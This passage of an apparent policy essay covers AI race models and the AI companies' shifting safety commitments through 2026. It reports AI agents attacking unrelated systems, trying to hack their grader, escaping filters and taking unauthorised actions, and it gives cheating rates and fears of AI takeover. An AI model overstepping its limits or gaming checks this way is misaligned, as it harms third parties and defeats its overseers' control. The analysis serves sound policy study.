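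This doesn't mean that secrecy is generally safer. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn how capable their rivals are and have no agreement to monitor, whereas inspectors in a stag hunt check whether rivals are holding back. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slow pace together.

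### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gives up a fixed amount of speed for each unit of safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm instead divides scarce resources between speed and safety as it tries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down.

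When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that reaches it, yet the firms still race.

To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rival. Suppose also that any AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster, in which each firm would lose 300.

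| Who builds AGI | Expected value to one firm |
|---|---|
| That firm | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20 |
| Its rival | −0.3 × 300 = −90 |
| Nobody | 0 |

A firm without rivals would not build AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm that stays out gets a payoff of −90, while one that joins with an even chance of winning has an expected payoff of −55. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

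If the only choice is whether to race, this example is a stag hunt, because each firm does best to stay out if its rival does. Both firms would welcome a rule that stopped both from racing. Bueno de Mesquita argues that this is one way to understand AI executives who call for regulation while investing billions of dollars in the race.

A worse disaster would not discourage the firms in this example. If it cost each firm 3,000, winning would be worth −830 and losing −900, so winning would still be better by 70. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that, in the timing of AGI, a loss that all the players share cancels out of each one's decision, however large it is.

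The loss cancels only if a firm's decision leaves the chance of disaster unchanged. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that skimps on safety makes disaster more likely, so it has some reason to care how bad the disaster would be. The argument also weakens if the firm responsible loses more than its rivals. Boeing bore most of the commercial cost of the MAX crashes, while Airbus did not have to ground its aircraft. If a disaster would have destroyed both companies, each would have had less reason to worry about which of them caused it.

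### When extra resources make firms safer

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. The extra resources can also make AGI less likely to cause a disaster when it arrives if the number of firms is below the critical market size, but they make a disaster more likely if it is above.

A plausible explanation is that a long wait for AGI hurts firms in a small market but benefits those in a crowded one. In a small market, AGI is worth having, so firms have a reason to hurry even apart from beating their rivals. Extra resources shorten the wait, so firms have less need to hurry and can spend more on safety. In a crowded market, AGI makes firms worse off on average, so each has a reason to hold back and prolong the wait. But if its rivals have more resources, AGI will probably come soon whatever one firm does, so holding back achieves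 less and firms spend more on speed.

Limiting access to computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms, even though it delays AGI. UChicago Harris describes several other policies that the researchers considered:

- Governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress.
- A firm could commit itself to a slower, safer approach in a way that rivals believe. In the model, the rivals then slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.
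- A government could fund a cautious AGI project of its own. Besides offering a safer route to AGI, it could lead private firms to take more care.

Promises to slow down and mergers each help only in some circumstances. A firm's promise has little effect if rivals doubt it, and mergers can raise prices, as they did for passengers at airports dominated by a few airlines. A merged firm would also still have no reason to consider most of the harm it might do to outsiders.

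### Does an extra competitor add danger?

In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams always mean more risk. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams lowers the risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

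Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found a more general exception. In his model, every developer ends up with a product, and looser safety restrictions make it more powerful. Developers compete for a prize or for shares of it. If any of them loosens its restrictions beyond some unknown point, everyone suffers a disaster, so everyone's risk depends on the least careful developer.

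Developers in this model all end up with equally loose restrictions, because a more careful developer would weaken its product without making the world any safer. How loose the restrictions become depends only on the developer that most wants to win. A single developer would be safer than any group of competitors. But if developers care less about winning than about avoiding a disaster, two competitors are more dangerous than three or more.

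The two models differ because of whose carelessness can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' simplest case, a team's precautions matter only if it wins. With ten teams, that chance is 10 percent, so the team gives little weight to the danger it creates. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer can cause the disaster whether or not it wins the prize, so extra rivals do not reduce its responsibility in this way. Extra rivals do make a slightly stronger product less likely to change who wins. With N equal developers, the effect of a small increase in power is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.09 for ten.

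Polborn's model seems closer to the present AI industry, where several companies sell powerful systems at the same time and a company can cause harm without leading. But he assumes that all developers face the same unknown danger point. If each system could fail for its own reasons, more developers would create more chances of failure. If ten developers each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk would be almost 10 percent, compared with about 2 percent for two developers.

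The effect of adding a competitor also depends on where its resources come from. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among more firms, whereas in Gan's model each new laboratory brings its own computing power. In Gan's numerical examples, total risk rises even when each laboratory slows down. For a government, breaking up an AI company is therefore a different question from admitting a foreign rival with its own data centres. No model gives a number of competitors that is safest in every case.

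### Waiting for a rival to take the first risk

Competition can also make firms too slow to release AI systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have each developed an AI system and must decide when to release it. Each can release early or spend the first period testing, though tests may miss a danger. The first to release keeps more than half of the market if its system proves safe, but the second can still earn something.

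If the two systems have similar flaws, a firm that releases early also shows its rival whether the rival's own system is dangerous. Each firm may then wait for the other to take the risk. When the firms learn little from tests, they might both earn more by releasing early, yet one or both hold back. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, and it resembles the free riding that Olson described.

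When tests are good, a firm learns less from a rival's release, and the advantage of being first can push both firms to release too early. This is more likely when their systems are similar, because one firm's success then makes the other's more likely, and being first is most valuable if the rival will also have a safe product to sell. There may also be two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both rush because each expects the other to.

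Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and so prevent further harm. This assumption raises the level of risk at which early release is profitable. For example, a single firm might earn 1 in each of two equally important periods from a safe system, and lose 4 in each period that an unsafe one is on the market. If the firm can withdraw the system, early release is profitable as long as the chance that the system is unsafe is below 33 percent. If it cannot, the chance must be below 20 percent. If a disaster ended the market altogether, the firm would have no second period in which to use what it had learned.

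Making a firm liable for all the harm it causes could discourage worthwhile releases, because the firm receives only part of the benefit. If consumers gain 2 for every 1 the firm earns, the firm's share is a third. Choi and colleagues show that, in this case, a firm without rivals will make the socially best choice if it pays for a third of the harm. With two firms, the right level of liability can align their joint interest with society's, but each may still rush to get ahead of the other. The researchers therefore see a case for direct regulation as well.

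### Sharing the winner's profits

One way to reduce the pressure to be first is a windfall clause, a company's promise to share its profits if they become extraordinarily large. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies this idea by building on Armstrong and colleagues' model. In that model, the clause works by lowering enmity, which is how much a team prefers its own success to a rival's, divided by how much it prefers its own success to a disaster.

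Suppose two teams each value their own success at 100, a rival's success at 0, and a disaster at −100. Enmity is then 100/200, or 0.5. If µ is 0.5 and neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

| Promise | Value of own success | Value of rival's success | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Winner gives half to the public | 50 | 0 | 0.33 | 25% |
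| Winner gives half to its rival | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Sharing with the rival works best because it gives both teams the same stake in a safe outcome. Giving money to the public makes winning less attractive, but that helps only if the teams fear a disaster for some reason besides losing the prize. If a disaster merely left them with nothing, enmity would be 1 with or without the gift, and the risk would not change.

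Promising before the race to pay out part of any enormous profits may cost a company little, since it will probably never earn them. The winner would have much more reason to break the promise, so enforcing it would require a court or government strong enough to make one of the richest companies in history pay.

Some sharing may happen without a promise. If AI customers buy from several companies, as governments did with Covid-19 vaccines, second place will be worth having and enmity will be lower than in a contest with one winner. But an early lead could last, according to Choi and colleagues, because customers may be reluctant to switch once an AI system has learned their habits, and a company with better AI may use it to build the next version faster.

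### If safety work also improves the product

Some precautions make a developer more competitive, because a system that follows instructions reliably and makes fewer mistakes is both safer and easier to sell. The bleakest results come from models that assume every precaution makes a developer less competitive.

A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each unit of safety still lowers a team's score by 1 point but also improves the product, which raises the score by b points. The net loss is 1 − b, and the equilibrium safety level rises from µ/(e · n) to µ/((1 − b) · e · n), up to a maximum of 1. If b is 0.5, the chance of disaster in the first two-team example falls from 50 percent to zero, but with five teams it falls only from 80 to 60 percent. Once b reaches 1, safety no longer slows any team down, so even bitter rivals choose the maximum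 safety level.

In practice, b probably varies between precautions. Customers soon notice if an AI system deletes their files, so a company that prevents this can expect more business. But they cannot easily tell how well a company has prepared for a rare loss of control. Competition may therefore lead a company to become steadily more reliable in everyday use while neglecting the precautions that matter most in a catastrophe.

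## AI companies' safety commitments under competition, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a similar system, LaMDA, but had shown it only to limited groups of outside users. Its executives thought false answers from a chatbot would hurt a large company's reputation more than a start-up's. ChatGPT's popularity made that caution look like a competitive disadvantage. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up its reviews of whether new products were fair and ethical.

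Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance". Within days the chatbot had produced threats against some users and a declaration of love for a journalist, and Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. An advertisement showed Bard giving a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway. Bloomberg reported that the manager in charge of ethical reviews had overruled members of her team who thought Bard was not ready. She replied that senior leaders had decided to release it, and only as a limited experiment.

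Google's faster reviews are the easiest change in this period to attribute to competition, because they came within weeks of a rival's success. However, the chatbots did little harm beyond embarrassing their makers.

OpenAI itself took longer over its next model, GPT-4. It finished training the model in August 2022, spent six months on safety work and released it in March 2023. It said it waited partly because it feared that racing would lower safety standards. But Microsoft had been running Bing's chatbot on GPT-4 for five weeks by then, so some of the public were using the model before OpenAI published its safety findings.

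### Why the usual incentives are weaker for AI

Three OpenAI researchers had described this danger before ChatGPT existed. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, and in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why those companies do not race to the bottom, each lowering its standards because the others do or may. They thought the most plausible answer was that customers, courts and regulators all make an unsafe drug expensive for the company that sells it.

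They expected all three to put less pressure on AI companies:

- Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one.
- Courts may struggle to hold one company responsible for harm spread across society, and a disaster could cost more than the company or its insurer can pay.
- Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to countries with looser rules.

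Askell and colleagues therefore feared the same spiral of corner-cutting as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But they acknowledged that being first might not be worth much in AI, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also thought companies would cooperate more easily if they trusted each other and had little to lose by being careful when others were not.

Google's $100 billion loss in market value suggests that investors can punish a public mistake. Customers have a harder time noticing that a company tested a model for days instead of months.

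### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess the risks of new models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless" and contrasted it with the six months allowed for testing GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper's sources attributed the change to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

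Smaller, more frequent updates and automated testing offer another explanation for part of the decline in testing time. OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that new methods let the company improve models more often and with less training, so it planned to run automated tests on every release and have human experts do deeper studies from time to time. A model that differs little from the previous one may not need six months of new testing. The six months for GPT-4 also included fixing problems, so comparing them with a tester's few days exaggerates the decline. But better automation does not easily explain the testers' complaints about thin resources, and competition is one reason for such frequent releases.

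Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, also gave outside testers only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). Under the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. In one to three weeks, testers can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But longer testing can delay a release, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the testers end up examining a version the public never uses.

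Some safety reports also came late or not at all. TechCrunch reported in spring 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without one. Google called its release experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not one of its most advanced models. Both companies were releasing models quickly, but nobody has shown that they held back the reports to keep up with a rival.

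### Promises that depend on rivals

By 2025, at least 12 AI companies had published or announced a safety framework, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. A framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. For example, a company might promise stronger safeguards before releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

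Three leading companies have linked some of these promises to what other companies do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) warned that the company's use of the measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind (2025), the company's AI laboratory, called security a collective-action problem because securing Google's own model does less good if thieves can steal an equally powerful one from another company. Google removed the warning in September 2025.

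OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, and then three conditions apply, which are listed in the table below. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and quoted Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival.

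Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic declined to promise that it would follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, but an appendix lists three situations in which it would still act.

| Company and date | If this happens | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar measures | It may not adopt its own |
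| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its safeguards if it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | It will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses the lead |
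| Anthropic, February 2026 | Every leading rival can make a strong case for safety | It will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A rival has a better precaution that is no harder to copy | It will try to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

None of Anthropic's three commitments requires the company to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. It does promise to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever others do.

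Google has kept a milder version of the same idea. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers what other public models can do when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk.

That reasoning works if one unsafe AI model is enough to let anyone do the damage, as Polborn assumes in making everyone's risk depend on the least careful developer, but it fails if each company's model can cause a separate disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company creates a 2 percent chance of disaster each year and four careful ones create 0.1 percent each. The combined risk is about 2.4 percent. If the careful companies relax until each creates 1.5 percent, each is still safer than the careless one, but the combined risk rises to about 7.7 percent.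 OpenAI's condition on overall risk should rule this out, but OpenAI decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase, and each company's share of the increase may look small.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was stricter and committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that a company that paused alone would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

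Yet Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It had also met its existing safety requirements at what it called a reasonable cost. It was responding to what it expected rivals to do, like a hunter who leaves his post because he doubts the others will stay at theirs.

In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models had come out.
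- Governments had acted slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation.
- Some safeguards might be impossible for one company. RAND, a research institute, described the highest level of protection against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The uncertain tests and the missing security technology would be problems even if Anthropic had no rivals. But under the old promise they could have forced Anthropic into a pause with no clear end, which would be much easier to accept if everyone else had to stop too. Competition was therefore probably the main reason the promise became too hard to keep.

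The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted. Their case is strong, because a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do is mainly useful when rivals do not stop, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before it faced that situation. Like the vaccine makers' pledge, the promise had no outside enforcer.

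The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited the February decision, and that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

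Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was sincere, but argued that his concern came second to his commercial ambitions, since he had not delayed the share sale. Later that month, however, Anthropic postponed training its next model. This was one of several voluntary pauses and delays in 2026.

Anthropic's defence depends on whether the world is safer with Anthropic at the front of the race. A long pause could do harm if Anthropic's example makes rivals more careful, because they would lose that example, but a pause looks much better if Anthropic's progress mainly pushes rivals to go faster.

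### How the frameworks changed

A broader record of the companies' revisions comes from Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies, commitment by commitment. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to a separate or less binding text. The revisions differed a good deal, as these examples show:

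| New version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all 12 revisions, the companies also added 173 commitments, so weakenings make up just under half of the changes. These counts cannot show whether the additions made up for the losses, since a promise to publish a report is not equivalent to a promise to stop training. When companies published an account of a revision, they failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Google, for instance, removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability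 levels.

Zhu relied heavily on AI models to classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently. Two other AI models classified a sample and labeled somewhat fewer of the changes as weakenings, but still a large majority.

Zhu did not test whether competition caused the loosening, and some of it has a more ordinary explanation. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full safety assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to run frequent tests instead of improving them. A company that writes rules for a technology it does not yet understand will get some wrong, and correcting those may mean loosening them. Google's April 2026 revision also fits poorly with a steady race to the bottom. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, called the revision an improvement overall, but found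 the governance section thin and noted that Google still relied mostly on its own judgment.

### Safety practices that spread between rivals

Amodei argues that companies can also raise each other's standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. The frameworks are his best example. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed within a few months, and Google published one in May 2024. OpenAI's 2025 version credits Anthropic for the idea of separate reports on a model's abilities and its safeguards, and Meta for helping to shape OpenAI's criteria for deciding which risks to track.

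Competition was only one reason the practice spread. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had proposed such policies earlier in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Many companies published theirs after promising governments, at a May 2024 summit in Seoul, that they would. California and the European Union have since made such policies part of their rules. The companies may have copied each other more to satisfy governments or shape future laws than to win customers.

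Safety frameworks that share a format can still offer different levels of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they differ in how often companies test their models, how much margin they leave before a danger threshold, and what they promise to do once a model crosses it. Anthropic's record also shows that an influential company can set an example for stronger or weaker commitments. If others follow its 2026 policy as they followed its 2023 one, more safety promises will depend on what rivals do.

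### Different results under the same pressure

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some performance for safety by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, though the previous model had scored only 33 percent. The removal mattered more than it would have at most companies because Moonshot later let anyone download the model, and a company cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people run.

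The sacrifice does not seem to have hurt Moonshot's position. In December the researcher Sebastian Raschka reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the downloadable models on a general index of AI progress. Skill at hacking is a small part of what most customers want, so this precaution may have lost the company little business.

Rivals also differ widely in how often their AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, cheat on those tasks. The security start-up Gray Swan published results from 25 test scenarios in its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026:

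| Model | Company | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Competition evidently does not force every company down to the same low standard. The rates for the two Google models differ nearly as much as the best and worst rates in the table, so a company's choices about a particular model matter a lot. OpenAI, whose testers had complained of rushed work in 2025, had the lowest rate. But the results cannot show whether these companies would have built more honest agents without rivals, because all of them were competing.

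An AI model that cheats or deletes a customer's files costs customers money, so the company has a commercial reason to prevent both. Customers see much less of a company's precautions against model theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on safety promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores cover only what companies had made public, and some may have kept good security secret.

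## The 2026 calls by AI companies to slow down together

By 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each tied some of their safety promises to what rivals did, but no agreement linked one company's restraint to another's. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) drew attention to a recent essay in which Anthropic looked for such a link. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same in a way everyone could verify.

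Over the next five months, staff and executives at several rival companies made similar appeals. They used the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over building their successors and progress speeds up beyond human control.

### From an open letter to delayed training

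In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The statement's website later listed 1,386 names.

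The first pauses came amid security failures. In one, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks.

Anthropic then paused part of its own training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead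 of ad hoc decisions.

On 12 September Amodei published a three-step plan. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet.

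*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down two days earlier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit outside evaluators too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Eight days after the essay, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused a much wider range of work. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet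 blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026).

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety projects.

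| Date in 2026 | Step | What it bound anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| July | Employees' statement | Nothing |
| August | OpenAI's first pause | OpenAI would stop some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| About 1 September | Anthropic's partial pause | Reassigned teams would return only after meeting security criteria |
| 12 September | Amodei's plan | Anthropic would admit outside evaluators; limits on speed were only a proposal |
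| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's second pause | OpenAI would not train, evaluate or give tools to its most capable models until it had checked the repair and tested its defences again |
| 30 November | Anthropic's delay | Pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January |
| 30 November | Anthropic's waiting period | As an experiment, Anthropic would not use a new frontier model to improve later models for its first 14 days |

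Each company that promised to stop or delay something made the decision alone and could reverse it alone. No company had agreed with a rival on how fast to develop AI.

### How much time the steps bought

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the effect of Anthropic's two November steps. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that delaying one training run by six weeks, while the rest of Anthropic's research continued, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The forecasters thought their model slightly underestimated the effect.

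The 14-day waiting period would do more if Anthropic applied it to every new model. The same group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer, meaning every company that builds AI at or near the highest capability available, to wait 60 to 90 days. That would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

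Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model themselves and found similar delays to superintelligence, of 37 days for a 14-day wait and 126 days for a 60-day one. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. All these figures come from one uncertain model of how AI speeds up its own development. Still, they fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain in September.

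The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he understood Amodei to be suggesting a slowdown to 50 km/h. After seeing the 14-day offer, he revised that figure to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei argues that six weeks is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both sides can be right, since Anthropic may lose much of its lead in six weeks and still do little to postpone the danger while its rivals keep working. A developer that slowed down alone in the second two-developer game faced the same poor trade-off.

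### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

A company might accept that cost if its restraint led its rival to hold back too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, worked out when two firms that care only about profit would do this without any government rule. Their model has four parts:

- Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is its total progress so far.
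- A safety threshold marks the capability that society can handle safely. It rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either rises above it, both face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs per year, given that it has not yet happened. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently.
- A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

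Two firms that start level at the threshold can race past it together or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as it does. The choice is easiest to calculate if the hazard is the same size, h, at every point above the threshold. If the firms discount future profits at a rate r, a profit stream growing at rate k is worth

1 / (r + h − k)

times its current yearly level. Let r be 0.15, g be 0.5, and the net growth in profits when both firms race, α − β, be 0.1.

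1. If both pace, profits grow half as fast, at 0.05, and there is no hazard. Each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 years of current profit.
2. If both race, profits grow at 0.1 under hazard h. Each firm is worth 1/(0.15 + h − 0.1) = 1/(0.05 + h).
3. The two values are equal when h is 0.05. Above that, both firms are better off pacing.

When the hazard is below 0.05, the firms prefer to race together, even if outsiders would lose far more than the firms gain. With a hazard of 0.04, racing is worth 11.1 to each firm, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33 percent. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms lose only their future profits in a disaster. They point out that firms would be more willing to slow down if they also counted the harm to society.

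### Why a shared preference for pacing is not enough

Suppose the hazard is 0.06, so both firms would rather pace together. Let α be 0.2 and β be 0.1, and assume for now that each firm must fix its speed in advance and can't respond to its rival.

| What one firm is worth, in years of current profit | Rival always paces | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| It always paces | 10 | 4.8 |
| It always races | 16.7 | 9.1 |

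This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the payoff of 10 from pacing together to the 9.1 from racing together. A hazard above 0.05 is therefore not enough by itself to make pacing an equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh's firms escape the dilemma because they can see each other's progress and respond at once. If one starts to race, the other does too, so the first firm gets about 9.1 instead of the 16.7 and would have done better to keep pacing. But pacing still depends on trust, which makes the game a stag hunt. A firm that expects its rival to race no matter what will race as well, because slowing down for good would leave it with 4.8.

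If the hazard is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm slightly ahead of its rival can gain by holding at the threshold for a while, even if the rival will never slow down. Neither firm is in danger until the rival catches up, because neither is above the threshold, and that short period of safety is worth more to the leading firm than its lead.

| Hazard | Range in this example | What the firms can settle on |
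|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Only racing |
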